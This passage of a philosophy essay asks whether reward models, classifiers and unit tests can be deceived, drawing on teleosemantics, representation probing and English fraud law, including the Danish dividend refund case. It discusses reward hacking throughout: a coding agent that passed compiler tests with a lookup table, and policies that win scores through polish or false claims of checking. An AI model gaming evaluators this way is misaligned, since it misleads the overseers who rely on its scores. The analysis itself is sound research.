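- (a) S elicits some behaviour B in the receiver.
- (b) It does so not because B benefits receivers in X, but because B benefits them in another situation, X′, which S makes more probable.
- (c) Sending S in X is part of the sender's strategy.
- (d) Selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from receivers' doing B in X.

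For the babblers, X is the presence of a predator, X′ is the presence of food, and B is approaching the adult. Natural selection or learning can provide the explanation that (b) requires, and the receiver does not need a belief or any other state that could be false.

A reward model could meet these conditions. Let S be polish, X a bad answer, X′ a good one and B a high score. Suppose the answers that people chose in the training data were mostly polished because they were mostly good. Training then made the model score polish highly because this lowered the training loss on good answers, which satisfies condition (b) if a lower loss counts as a benefit. In a similarly loose sense, policy training meets (c) and (d), since the high scores that polished bad answers receive cause it to maintain polish.

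But suppose that people often chose polished answers that were bad. Raising the scores of bad answers then also lowered the training loss. The model's response to polish therefore developed partly in X itself, and (b) fails for the same reason that it fails when an animal uses one call for two predators. Two reward models with different training histories could therefore give the same flawed answer the same score, but the answer would exploit only one of them.

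A unit test accepts 5 because a programmer wrote it that way, not because it learned to, so it doesn't meet (b) as Birch explains it. This would make a reward model closer than a unit test to a victim of deception. But one could extend (b) to cover design. The programmer made the test accept 5 because correct functions return 5, not because it is useful to pass a function that always returns 5. Under the extended condition, the constant function exploits the test just as polish exploits the reward model. Anyone who thinks the two cases differ must explain why a trained response is more open to deception than a designed one.

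An adversarial picture meets (a) if the network's label counts as behaviour, and it meets (b) if the pattern in it made that label more likely to be right in the training pictures. A single attack would fail (d), because no selection has maintained it. The evolutionary algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues used comes closer to meeting (d), since it selected pictures for how highly the network scored them.

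Meeting Birch's conditions would not show that anyone had fooled a network in the ordinary sense, because he offers "biological deception" as a technical term for behavioural ecology and gives little weight to ordinary intuitions about the word. Artiga and Paternotte think that deception essentially requires the target to misrepresent the world, which definitions built only from signals, responses and payoffs tend to leave out. One objection is that bacteria seem able to communicate without representing anything, so perhaps they can also deceive one another. Artiga and Paternotte reply that bacteria may have a minimal form of cognition or, if they don't, that they only seem to deceive because their behaviour has features that usually accompany deception, such as a benefit to the sender and harm to the receiver. If reward models turned out to have no states with false content, the second reply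 could also explain why people say that outputs fool these models.

### Intentions and selection

Whether a case is deception can also depend on the deceiver's intent. On the traditional definition, the deceiver must intend to cause a false belief. A spammer who regards a filter as a mere mechanism intends it to let his message through, but doesn't intend it to believe anything. On this definition, he hasn't deceived the filter, even if it turns out to have beliefs.

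On the functional definitions, it matters why an output became common. Training reinforces a hacked output because it scores well, but the output's function could still include misinforming. Evolution favoured the *Photuris* flash because it brought food, and it brought food by misleading males. A hacked output could likewise score well by putting the reward model into a false state about the answer's quality, in which case misinforming would be part of what training selected.

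An output cannot have the function of misinforming the reward model if the model doesn't represent quality at all, or if it correctly represents the output's flaw but gives a high score anyway. The policy's training algorithm receives only the score, so the training record cannot establish whether the output has that function.

The lookup table that passed for a C compiler is a simpler case, because the search procedure selected it for its test scores. Any belief a developer formed that the program compiles C played no part in the selection, so causing that belief was a side effect, like the thumping of a heart. If developers instead repeatedly chose which version to keep based on the test results, their false beliefs would help explain why the lookup table survived, and misleading them could become its function.

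## Whether a classifier or reward model can be mistaken

If a man who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale while holding a 5 kg bag, the scale shows 75 kg. That reading is correct for the total load but wrong for the man. Whether it counts as an error depends on what he wants to know, not on anything inside the scale. The states of a classifier or reward model may likewise be right or wrong only for the people who use them. If so, an adversarial input could mislead those people but could not deceive the network, because it could not put the network into a false state.

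But a person who mistakes a stick for a snake is wrong whether or not anyone else has a use for her opinion. Philosophers have tried to explain why, and some of their explanations might also apply to neural networks.

### Misrepresentation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Her mental state is a misrepresentation because it has the content "cat" but is about paper. To say that the state is wrong in its own right, and not just to an onlooker, we need to explain how it came to mean "cat" without relying on anyone's interpretation of it.

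On the simplest account, a state represents whatever causes it, which makes mistakes impossible. Crumpled paper caused this one, so the state would mean "cat or crumpled paper" and would be correct. Every other apparent mistake would likewise add its cause to what the state means. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to Jerry Fodor.

Fred Dretske started instead from the information that one thing carries about another. On his strict definition, a state indicates a condition only if, given suitable background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring it. If squirrels start ringing doorbells, the sound no longer indicates a visitor. This definition also leaves no room for error, because a state that can occur without the condition doesn't indicate it.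 *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that looser notions of information might allow for error.

Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions, so a state can represent a condition that does not hold. The function comes from a history of selection, as the heart's function of pumping blood does.

Dretske tested his theory on the example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them down into the low-oxygen sediment they need to survive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "fooling" them, in quotation marks. If the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, the bacteria misrepresent where it is. If the function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field,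 they make no mistake. Dretske concluded that his theory, as it stood, did not determine which function the magnets have.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander offered different ways to decide such cases. Philosophers often use frogs as the example, because a frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose an experimenter tosses a small dark pellet past a frog, and the frog swallows it.

Millikan looks at the system that uses the frog's visual state to catch prey. That system survived because it fed frogs, which it did only when there was food where they snapped. The state therefore means "frog food", and it misrepresents the pellet. The state need not have been reliable, as long as it coincided with food often enough to help frogs survive.

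Neander looks at the system that produces the state. Natural selection favoured a visual system that responds to small, dark, moving things. It cannot have favoured one that responds to nutritional value, because frogs' eyes are not sensitive to that. The state therefore means something like "small, dark, moving thing", so the frog that swallows the pellet has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Neander's theory still allows for mistakes, for example when a frog with brain damage snaps at the experimenter's hand.

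No theory is generally accepted. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophers' blog, reports a conversation in which three philosophers said nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The blogger thought the theories had made important progress.

### What "gibbon" means to a classifier

GoogLeNet is wrong to label the altered image of a panda "gibbon" if the internal state that produces the label means "gibbon". But we could also take that state to mean "gibbon, or panda with this noise", which would make the network right. We would have to interpret it this way if states simply meant whatever causes them.

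The natural reply is that training determines what the state means. The training algorithm kept weights that produced "gibbon" for pictures people had labelled "gibbon", because those weights lowered the loss. Training included no pandas with this noise, so the network did not acquire the function of detecting such pandas.

This seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the answer depend on how the network was trained, as Birch's definition of deception does. If an attacker had slipped many noisy panda images into the training set with the label "gibbon", responding to the noise would have lowered the training loss. On this view, the state would mean "gibbon or noisy panda", and the network would not be mistaken in giving the label, although its users would still be misled.

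Another candidate, "picture with pixel patterns typical of gibbon photographs", is also harder to rule out through training. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) summarises several competing theories of adversarial examples. One is that they exploit patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people do not use. If so, the altered panda picture may really contain patterns typical of gibbon photographs, just as the pellet really is small and dark.

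Neander calls the frog correct, but her theory can still count the classifier as mistaken, because she adds a rule for systems that respond to one thing by means of another. A frog responds to a moving object by responding to the light that reaches its eyes. Its state represents the object because selection favoured the response to light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round. Similarly, a classifier responds to a gibbon's visible shape and fur by responding to pixels. If training favoured the pixel patterns because they came from the shape and fur, the classifier's state represents the animal's appearance, and it is false of a panda. If the patterns came from something else, such as the foliage behind gibbons, this argument fails.

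In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier contrasts Neander's view with a rival on which a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with, even if that isn't what causes the state. The rival view suits classifiers quite well, since the training loss depends on how closely the outputs match the labels. But in the training data, the outputs varied with gibbons, with gibbon-like pixel patterns and with people's labels. The altered panda image has the pixel patterns, but it doesn't show a gibbon and people still call it a panda. So the classifier is mistaken if its state means "gibbon" or "what people call a gibbon", but not if it means "gibbon-like pixels".

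### Designers' purposes

A bathroom scale also has a function, because its designers made it to show people's weight, so a wrong reading is wrong by their standard. If that were enough for misrepresentation, a unit test could misrepresent too, and it would be mistaken in the same sense as a classifier. For example, a programmer may mean a pass to indicate that some code adds two numbers, but a test that only checks 2 + 3 will also pass code that always returns 5.

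Theories like those of Dretske, Millikan and Neander aim to explain content that does not derive from anyone else's intentions, so they cannot rely on designers' purposes. Training is an awkward case for these theories because the algorithm adjusts the weights without any intention, but people chose the pictures, the labels and the loss function. Those choices do not necessarily make people the source of the network's content, since a dog trainer also chooses which behaviour to reward, and the dog's expectation of a biscuit is still its own.

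A better reason for doubt is that most classifiers stop learning once they are in use. Mislabelling a panda has no effect on a classifier with fixed weights, whereas a frog that keeps snapping at pellets goes hungry. Dretske once held that a creature can represent a definite feature of the world only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, which would exclude a network with fixed weights. Barry Loewer objected that every creature stops learning when it dies, so there is always a final list of the ways it learned to detect something. Dretske later stopped requiring the ability to keep learning for content in general, but still required it for content that explains behaviour.

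On another view, people's purposes are what matters. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats language models as philosophers of science treat scientific models, and argues that they represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct. If reward models similarly represent their makers' standard for good answers, an overrated answer shows that the model is inaccurate, much as a misplaced road shows that a map is, but it doesn't show that the model was deceived.

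### Reward models and misled raters

Even in a reward model's training data, what people chose can differ from what is good. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the reward model as one that "learns to predict what users will like". If that is its function, it is not mistaken when its prediction matches the choice of a misled rater.

Suppose that 73% of raters prefer a polished but false answer to a plain and true one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss on their comparisons is lowest when the false answer scores one point higher, since σ(1) = 0.73. The average loss is then

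0.73 × 0.31 + 0.27 × 1.31 = 0.58

If the true answer scored one point higher instead, the average loss would be

0.73 × 1.31 + 0.27 × 0.31 = 1.04

So training would push the network away from the ranking its developers want. If training determines what the scores mean, the scores are correct, and the raters are the ones who were fooled.

This argument covers only answers that would also mislead raters. A policy in training can also find answers that score highly even though almost no rater would choose them. In that case, the reward model is wrong about people's preferences as well as about quality. Developers could distinguish the two cases by showing a hacked output to people like the original raters, alongside the answer it beat.

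The argument also leaves open whether something inside the network represents quality. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that tracking the truth can be a means to a different goal, in reply to sceptics who say that a language model cannot have beliefs because all it does is predict text. Evolution favoured reproduction, but people form many true beliefs because these helped their ancestors reproduce. A reward model could likewise estimate an answer's quality as a step towards predicting what raters would say, since raters usually prefer better answers. That estimate could be wrong even when the final score matches the raters' judgement.

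### Misclassification

Researchers who attack classifiers rarely discuss any of this. They need only a standard for wrong labels, and Freiesleben complains that the field has not clearly formalised one. Many attacks search for an altered input x′ that solves

argmin d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y_des)

where d measures the distance from the original input x, f(x′) is the model's output, y_des is the output the attacker wants, d′ measures how far apart those outputs are, and λ sets how much that counts. The true label appears nowhere in the formula. A search of this kind finds inputs that change the output, and for images the new output usually happens to be wrong.

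The same formula can produce counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have received a loan if her salary had been €5,000 higher. To show that these explanations differ from adversarial examples, Freiesleben imagines a classifier that is always right. Someone could still alter a picture of a 3 until the classifier called it a 9, but only by making it a picture of a 9. The classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

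He therefore defines an adversarial example as a nearby input with a different label that is also misclassified, meaning that f(x′) ≠ y_true. The true label usually comes from expert human judgement. Some inputs have no true label, because experts disagree or because the input is unrealistic, so they cannot be adversarial examples. This seems to exclude many of the static-like "fooling images" that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, even though the networks labelled them with near-certainty.

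Freiesleben acknowledges that relying on true labels is a limitation and suggests looking at causes instead. If the applicant gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has, the model has responded to something that should make no difference. An adversarial example could be defined as a small change to a causally irrelevant feature that alters the output. This would explain why the output is unjustified without requiring anyone to label the new input, but it requires knowledge of the real causes, and he doubts that causal models are the right way to describe pixels. On either definition, the standard of correctness lies outside the network, so a classifier can misclassify a picture, in Freiesleben's sense, without having any state that misrepresents it.

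### Tests for representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers criteria that researchers can test on a network's internal states. She imagines that the language model BERT, which developers have trained to judge grammar, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding asks what would have to be true for that explanation to be correct, and proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

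- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

If a probe can predict a property from a model's activations on new inputs, that is evidence that the activations contain information about the property. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers edit the activations to make probes less certain about the property, while changing other information as little as possible. For instance, after an edit to information about whether a subject is singular, a model that gave "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1% might give each 50%. If the model instead switched to "was" and "were", its performance might also suffer, but this would not show that it had been using information about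 number.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers edit the activations towards the correct value. If changing the representation of "waltzes" from verb to noun makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence, this supports the explanation that BERT had misrepresented the word. Activations that carry no information about parts of speech don't represent the word's part of speech, so they don't misrepresent it either.

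Harding takes the task and the measure of success on it as given, and doesn't try to settle where content ultimately comes from. For a reward model, the choice of measure can decide whether a state counts as a misrepresentation. Suppose an internal estimate of quality is too high for a polished falsehood, and correcting it lowers the score. If success means ranking answers by quality, the correction improves the output, so the estimate was a misrepresentation. If success means agreeing with misled raters, the correction makes the output worse, so the same activations fail Harding's test for misrepresentation.

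*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the criteria makes claims about representation less general and therefore less explanatory. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. But whether or not that criterion belongs in a definition of representation, it is the most important one for deciding whether a network can be deceived.

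Harding's tests apply to parts of a system. A person's visual system can represent a line as longer than it is even when the person knows it is not that long, so a false representation inside a reward model does not show that the model as a whole believes anything.

### Standards for belief

Researchers can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model has no use for the winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose to look inside it for a state that marks sentences as true or false. Such a state is more like a belief the better it meets four standards:

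- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** it guides what the model does.

High accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test data. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had identified true statements with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had not found a general marker of truth. A probe for quality in a reward model could fail similarly if it had learned to recognise answers that raters like or answers in a confident tone.

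An image classifier does poorly by these standards. Its outputs always add up to 1, as probabilities should, but it can't represent "not a gibbon" or "a gibbon and a panda" as separate claims. A reward model takes text as input, so researchers could check whether an internal quality estimate stays the same when they rephrase an answer, falls when they negate a true claim in it, and works for medicine as well as for history. Meeting these standards would make the estimate more like a belief, but only to a degree.

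Herrmann and Levinstein note that many accounts of belief don't require any particular internal state. Daniel Dennett's well-known account, for example, holds roughly that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. This makes it much easier for a machine to qualify, since nobody has to find a belief inside it.

But attributing a belief to a system is useful only if it helps us predict what the system will do. If we say a classifier believes that a picture shows a gibbon, we can predict that it will output "gibbon", and little else. If we say a unit test believes that a function is correct, we can predict only that the test will pass, which anyone can work out from the code. With a reward model, we can predict somewhat more. If a false claim had fooled the model, it should also score later answers that rely on the claim higher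 than answers that correct it. If it scored all these answers on polish alone, we could predict its behaviour better from their polish than from a supposed belief.

### Three ways to overrate an answer

When a reward model scores a flawed answer above a sound one, there are three possibilities for its internal state. With a *false quality signal*, the model's internal estimate of the flawed answer's quality is too high. With an *unused quality signal*, the activations carry the information that the answer is bad, but the score does not reflect it. With *no quality signal*, the model tracks only surface features such as polish, and its activations carry no further information about quality.

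The scores can be the same in each case. Suppose a toy reward model has a hidden state with at most two numbers, q for estimated quality and p for polish:

| Case | Sound answer | Flawed answer | How the model computes the score | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False quality signal | q = 2, p = 2 | q = 3, p = 3 | score = q | 2 and 3 |
| Unused quality signal | q = 2, p = 2 | q = −1, p = 3 | score = p | 2 and 3 |
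| No quality signal | p = 2 | p = 3 | score = p | 2 and 3 |

Researchers could distinguish a false quality signal from an unused or missing one by editing the hidden state. If the signal is false, lowering q for the flawed answer from 3 to −1 would bring its score below the sound answer's. If the signal is unused, q is already correct, and changing it doesn't affect the score. If the signal is missing, there is no q to edit. Real cases can be mixed. A reward head might give quality some weight but polish far more, so the flaw lowers the score, but not enough. A single model may also overrate different answers for different reasons.

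Of these cases, a false quality signal comes closest to the network being deceived. The network's score depends on a state that tracks quality on ordinary answers, but the flawed answer makes that state wrong. If training gave the state the function of tracking quality, the state misrepresents the answer. The case for misrepresentation is stronger if the state responds to many different signs of quality, such as correct arithmetic and consistent claims, because it is then harder to argue that the state represents only one of them. Even so, the state may not be a belief.

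A quality signal that doesn't affect the score is harder to interpret. Without evidence that it affects something else, it is safer to say that the information is present than that the model "knows better", like an employee who notices that an invoice is fake but pays it anyway. Knowledge normally affects what someone does, and this signal fails the standard of use set by Harding and by Herrmann and Levinstein. The information may be left over from the model's earlier training as a language model, when it helped to predict text.

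Another reading is that the model's final output is mistaken even though an earlier internal state is not. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. Her visual system is wrong, although she is not. A reward model outputs only a score, so one could say that it has no equivalent of the person who knows better. This reading requires the score to mean that the answer is good. If it means that raters would choose the answer, and they would, then nothing in the model is wrong, because it has registered the flaw and correctly predicted that people will overlook it.

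The claim that a model has no quality signal has to be about what a probe of limited power can extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. If the same holds for quality, a powerful enough probe could use the activations to find any flaw that is detectable in the text. The claim also needs a baseline, and *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to measure what activations add to one. For a reward model, researchers could compare a probe given only surface features with one given the activations too. If the second predicts quality no better, the model has no quality signal that probes of that kind can find.

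A model that tracks only polish measures polish correctly, and the developers are wrong to treat its score as a measure of quality. The model has no state that represents quality, so it does not mistake polish for quality, just as a lock opened by sliding a card past the latch does not mistake the card for a key.

The main objection to this comparison comes from Millikan's account of the frog. The frog detects only small, dark, moving things, yet on her view it represents food, because the response is for catching food. By the same reasoning, a reward model that detects only polish could represent quality, if training favoured the response to polish because polished answers were usually good. It would then misrepresent a polished falsehood as good, even though polish is its only information about quality. On Neander's view, the model would represent only polish, because it is sensitive to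 nothing else, and the comparison with a lock would hold. Measurements of a reward model's activations can show that it responds only to polish, but they cannot settle this disagreement, which is also unresolved for the frog.

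## How courts have treated machines given false information

Courts have had to decide whether a machine was deceived because someone's liability depended on the answer. Their rulings are weak evidence about whether machines have minds or what a machine's internal states represent, because the courts were not deciding those questions. But in a recent case about £1.4 billion of tax refunds, an English judge had to distinguish a system misled by false statements from one that people had merely exploited, and he did so in a way that does not require the system to believe anything.

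### From deception to false representation

According to a published digest of *Davies v Flackett* (1973), an early English authority, one cannot deceive a machine because it has no mind. The digest adds that this may not hold under the Theft Acts, which created the main deception offences.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, also treated deception as requiring a human victim in *DPP v Ray* (1974), although the case involved no machine. A man ate a meal in a restaurant, decided not to pay, stayed in his seat until the waiter had left the room, and ran. The Lords restored his conviction because, by staying seated, he had led the waiter to believe he still intended to pay. Lord Morris said that deception requires some person who has been deceived. If the man had slipped past an automatic barrier instead, he would have deceived nobody.

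This left a gap in the law. Theft meant dishonestly appropriating another person's property, intending to deprive them of it permanently. It did not require deception, so a person who used a fake coin to get chocolate from a vending machine could still be a thief. But a service is not property. According to *Fraud* (2002), a report by the Law Commission, the official body for law reform in England and Wales, obtaining a service by giving a machine false information might not be an offence.

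Because of this gap, a person who lied to a machine might commit no offence, while two people who planned the same lie together might be guilty of conspiracy to defraud. That old common-law crime did not require deception, and two people could commit it by agreeing to do something that either could lawfully have done alone. The Commission listed obtaining a service by giving false information to a machine among the conduct that prosecutors could reach only through this crime. It recommended abolishing conspiracy to defraud and the eight deception offences, and creating two new offences, fraud and obtaining services dishonestly, neither of which would depend on deceiving anyone.

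Before Parliament acted, *Davies v Flackett* came up again in *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004). Holmes was awaiting extradition to Germany on suspicion of a deception offence and argued there was too little evidence that the alleged conduct would be an offence in England. What counted as "deception" could therefore affect whether he had to stand trial in Germany.

The Fraud Act 2006 largely avoids the problem. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The representation must be untrue or misleading, and the person must know that it is or might be, but nobody has to believe it. The official notes to the Act give the example of someone who misuses a credit card. By handing it over, he represents that he has authority to use it, and it does not matter whether this deceives the merchant.

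Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it "to any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", for example by entering a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal. The Law Commission had thought it unclear whether anyone could make a representation to a machine, but considered such a provision unnecessary. According to the notes, the wording is broad because it would be artificial to treat software differently from older systems, such as the post, in which a false statement might also never reach a person.

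A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to show that a card terminal believed anything, but does have to identify a false representation that the defendant made. This may be difficult with an adversarial image, because it is not obvious what a pattern of tiny pixel changes represents.

Under section 263 of the German Criminal Code, fraud requires the offender to cause or maintain an error in a person's mind. A separate offence, computer fraud under section 263a, covers causing a financial loss by influencing the result of a data-processing operation, for instance by using incorrect data. It requires an effect on the machine's output in place of a person's error, much as researchers define "fooling" a classifier as changing its label.

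In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Ryan Calo, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues argued that it is uncertain whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US federal law against hacking, covers tricks such as altering a road sign so that a driverless car misreads it. When the Act was passed, hacking typically meant breaking into a computer, but someone who alters a sign doesn't break into anything. This resembles the question of whether a perturbation is evidence or tampering, since the altered sign reaches the car through its camera, as any other sign would.

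### The Danish dividend refunds

People can also sue for deceit in the civil courts, where a claimant, unlike a prosecutor under the Fraud Act, has to prove that the false statement worked. That requirement was decisive in the Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025). Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, had paid about £1.4 billion on 4,170 claims for dividend tax refunds between 2012 and 2015. Mr Justice Andrew Baker found that none of these claims was valid, but he dismissed SKAT's case against every defendant who disputed liability.

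Danish companies had to withhold 27% of each dividend and pay it to SKAT as tax. Some foreign shareholders, including American pension funds, were exempt under tax treaties and could claim that tax back. The defendants arranged trades in which the parties agreed to a sale of shares by the day the company declared a dividend, but completed it only after the date that determined which shareholders would receive the dividend. The funds were then credited with a "dividend compensation payment" instead of a dividend. The Danish company had not withheld tax from that payment, so SKAT owed the funds no refund.

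To claim a refund, an agent sent SKAT a form and a credit advice, in which the financial firm holding the fund's account reported a payment relating to a dividend. Nearly all the claims went to a clerk, Sven Nielsen, who was processing 70 to 80 a day by 2015. He checked that the agent had used the right form, that the figures were consistent and that there was evidence of the fund's tax status. He had learned the job in the mid-1980s, and nobody had taught him what it meant in Danish tax law to own a share.

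SKAT said that the form and the credit advice falsely stated that the funds were shareholders who had received dividends, and that the Danish companies had withheld tax from the payments. The judge found that neither document made these statements. Three of the four agents had also sent cover letters that might have falsely implied that tax had been withheld. But Nielsen paid no attention to cover letters, and would have handled the claims the same way if the letters had just said "Herewith completed Form 06.003, for your attention".

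The judge did not think that the defendants were honest. He rejected the evidence of Sanjay Shah, who founded the Solo Capital group, that he had believed the refund claims to be valid. He also found that Shah and others had concealed how the trades worked, because they sensed that SKAT might otherwise challenge the claims. But he concluded that they had not thought anyone was telling SKAT anything untrue. Shah had said in a television interview that if there was a big sign on the street saying "please help yourself", he or somebody else would. (A Danish court has convicted Shah on criminal charges over the scheme. The judge treated this as irrelevant, because he had to decide the English claims on the evidence before him.)

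### Systemic reliance

A false statement need not be the only reason for a claimant's decision, but the claim fails if the claimant would have done the same without it. If the statement was likely to influence the decision, courts presume that it did, and this presumption is especially hard to rebut when the speaker was dishonest. SKAT relied on this presumption and also argued that Nielsen had understood the alleged statements and acted on them, consciously or subconsciously. After hearing Nielsen's evidence, the judge concluded that his work was purely clerical and that he had not relied on the alleged statements at all.

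Finally, SKAT argued that its system had relied on the statements even if no person had thought about them. In *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007), the court had found such reliance where a computer did the processing. The Commercial Court called it systemic reliance and explained it with the example of an online application. Suppose applicants make a statement by ticking a box, and the software rejects any application without the tick. If an applicant ticks the box falsely and the software accepts the application, the false statement has induced the acceptance.

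It matters why the system works as it does. Its designers must have made it give that output for those inputs because they believed that anyone providing the inputs would be making the statement. They rely in advance on what applicants will state, and the system completes that reliance each time it processes an application.

The judge saw no reason to limit this to computers. A clerk might check by hand that the box is ticked without thinking about what it means, or might even misunderstand the form completely. If his understanding makes no difference to whether he approves the application, for the purposes of causation it "may as well not have happened".

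On this reasoning, a false statement can mislead an organisation even if the software or clerk that processes the statement does not believe it. A finding of systemic reliance would therefore not show that a machine had a false belief, or even a false internal state. The clerk whose understanding has no effect on his decisions resembles a reward model with a quality signal that it does not use. On the judge's approach, that signal would not prevent a finding of reliance, because it played no part in the score.

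SKAT's argument failed on the facts. It called no witness with first-hand knowledge of how its refund system was designed, and its own records suggested that the system was not designed to rely on the alleged statements. In 2006 a French company, BT Opera, claimed a refund of more than half the total tax on a Danish company's dividend, although the Danish company's website showed that another shareholder owned 88.2% of its shares. SKAT's officials discussed how trades around the dividend date could affect refunds, and recognised that the usual documents would not reveal such trades. They asked BT Opera for more documents and eventually paid.

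SKAT later simplified its form, no longer requiring the Danish company to certify that it had deducted tax. In 2012, an official wrote that he dared not quantify SKAT's losses from unjustified refunds. Payments under the scheme rose from 223 million kroner in 2010 to 4.1 billion in 2014. For Carlsberg's 2015 dividend, the claims in the case amounted to 75% of all the tax due. The judge thought it impossible that a process that checked for share ownership could have produced such results.

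He also found that SKAT would still have paid if a credit advice had stated outright that it concerned a dividend compensation payment. It is hard to see how a false statement to the contrary could have caused the payments if the truth would not have prevented them.

SKAT also argued that it trusted taxpayers to do the right thing. The judge answered that general trust is not enough for a claim of deceit, which requires reliance on the particular statements alleged. SKAT did not allege that each agent had implicitly stated that its client was entitled to a refund, which might have been a better argument.

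The Commercial Court's *Press Summary* (2025) describes SKAT's controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", and distinguishes exploiting them from misleading SKAT. The weakness of the controls mattered as evidence that SKAT had paid for reasons unrelated to the alleged statements. It was not itself a defence, because a successful liar is liable even if the victim should have spotted the lie.

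The Court of Appeal may yet disagree. A judge refused SKAT permission to appeal (Dourou, *Denmark Has Until Dec. 12 To Appeal £1.4B Cum-Ex Defeat*, 2025), but SKAT obtained it in January 2026. The hearing is due in March 2027, according to *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Dechert. SKAT's Supreme Court victory in July 2026 concerned a separate claim against another firm (Solicitors Journal, *Supreme Court narrows issue estoppel doctrine in Skatteforvaltningen v MCML ruling*, 2026). Later courts also might not adopt the judge's explanation of systemic reliance, because SKAT failed to prove such reliance and the explanation was therefore not necessary to the result.

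### Unit tests and reward models under the reliance test

A language model in training is not a legal person and cannot be liable for deceit. We can still ask whether its output contains a false statement, and whether people designed the evaluator to rely on statements of that kind.

A unit test that calls add(2, 3) does not rely on any statement by the function's author. People write tests so that they do not have to take the author's word that the code works. The function that always returns 5 would pass even if its author wrote in a comment that it did nothing else. The result also does not depend on whether the program is an honest attempt at the task, though submitting it for testing could be said to imply that it is. In this respect the test is like SKAT's process, which did not depend on the cover letters.

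The judge said that SKAT had failed to check the information it received, and that this information, even if accurate, did not establish that a refund was due. Similarly, an accurate test result does not establish that a program works on other inputs. By the judge's reasoning, the coding agent that used a lookup table to pass the visible tests for a C compiler exploited those tests but did not mislead them.

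A small change to the procedure could alter this conclusion. Suppose a company accepts programs through a web form, and authors must tick a box to state that their program contains no stored test answers. An author who falsely ticks the box has misled the company, because the company designed the form to rely on that statement. This is true even though the company runs the same tests as before and no part of the system has acquired a belief.

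The reliance test is harder to apply to a reward model, because nobody decides in advance exactly which features of an answer will raise its score. Suppose raters often preferred answers containing the sentence "I checked this calculation" because they assumed it was true. Training would then teach the reward model to score such answers more highly. If a policy adds the sentence without checking anything, this looks quite similar to falsely ticking the box, because the raters relied on that kind of statement and training built the effects of their reliance into the model.

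But the raters did not design the reward model, and its developers may not know that the sentence affects the score. A learned association may not be able to replace a designer's view of what an input states. Developers would have a stronger case if they had told raters to reward answers that report a check, on the assumption that such reports would be true. If they had only collected preferences and trained on them, they would be in much the same position as SKAT, which could not show that anyone had designed its system with the alleged statements in mind.

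Developers could at least find out whether the statement influenced the score. They could delete the sentence, or change it to "I did not check this calculation", and score the answer again:

- If neither change affects the score, the statement made no difference, like the agents' cover letters.
- If both changes lower the score, the model is sensitive to the claim that someone checked the calculation.
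- If deleting the sentence lowers the score but negating it does not, the model is probably responding to words such as "checked" and not to what the sentence states.

In the last case, the sentence raises the score, but it would be odd to say the model relied on the statement, since the opposite statement would have worked just as well.

Many hacked outputs score highly because of something that is not a statement. Conduct can imply a representation, as handing over a credit card does, but it is hard to say what polished prose represents, and a bare colon that an LLM judge accepts represents nothing. Under the reliance test, these outputs exploit the evaluator, even if polish gave a reward model a false internal estimate of an answer's quality. The test depends on how people designed the system to treat statements, not on whether its internal states are accurate.

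The setting in which someone submits an image may imply a statement about it. A customer who sends an insurer a photograph of her car implies that it shows the car as it is. If she has altered the pixels so that the insurer's classifier reports damage that isn't there, her implied statement is false, and the insurer may well have designed its system to rely on it. A researcher who submits an image with the same alterations to test a classifier's robustness makes no such statement. Only the customer would have misled anyone, even though the classifier could process both images in the same way.

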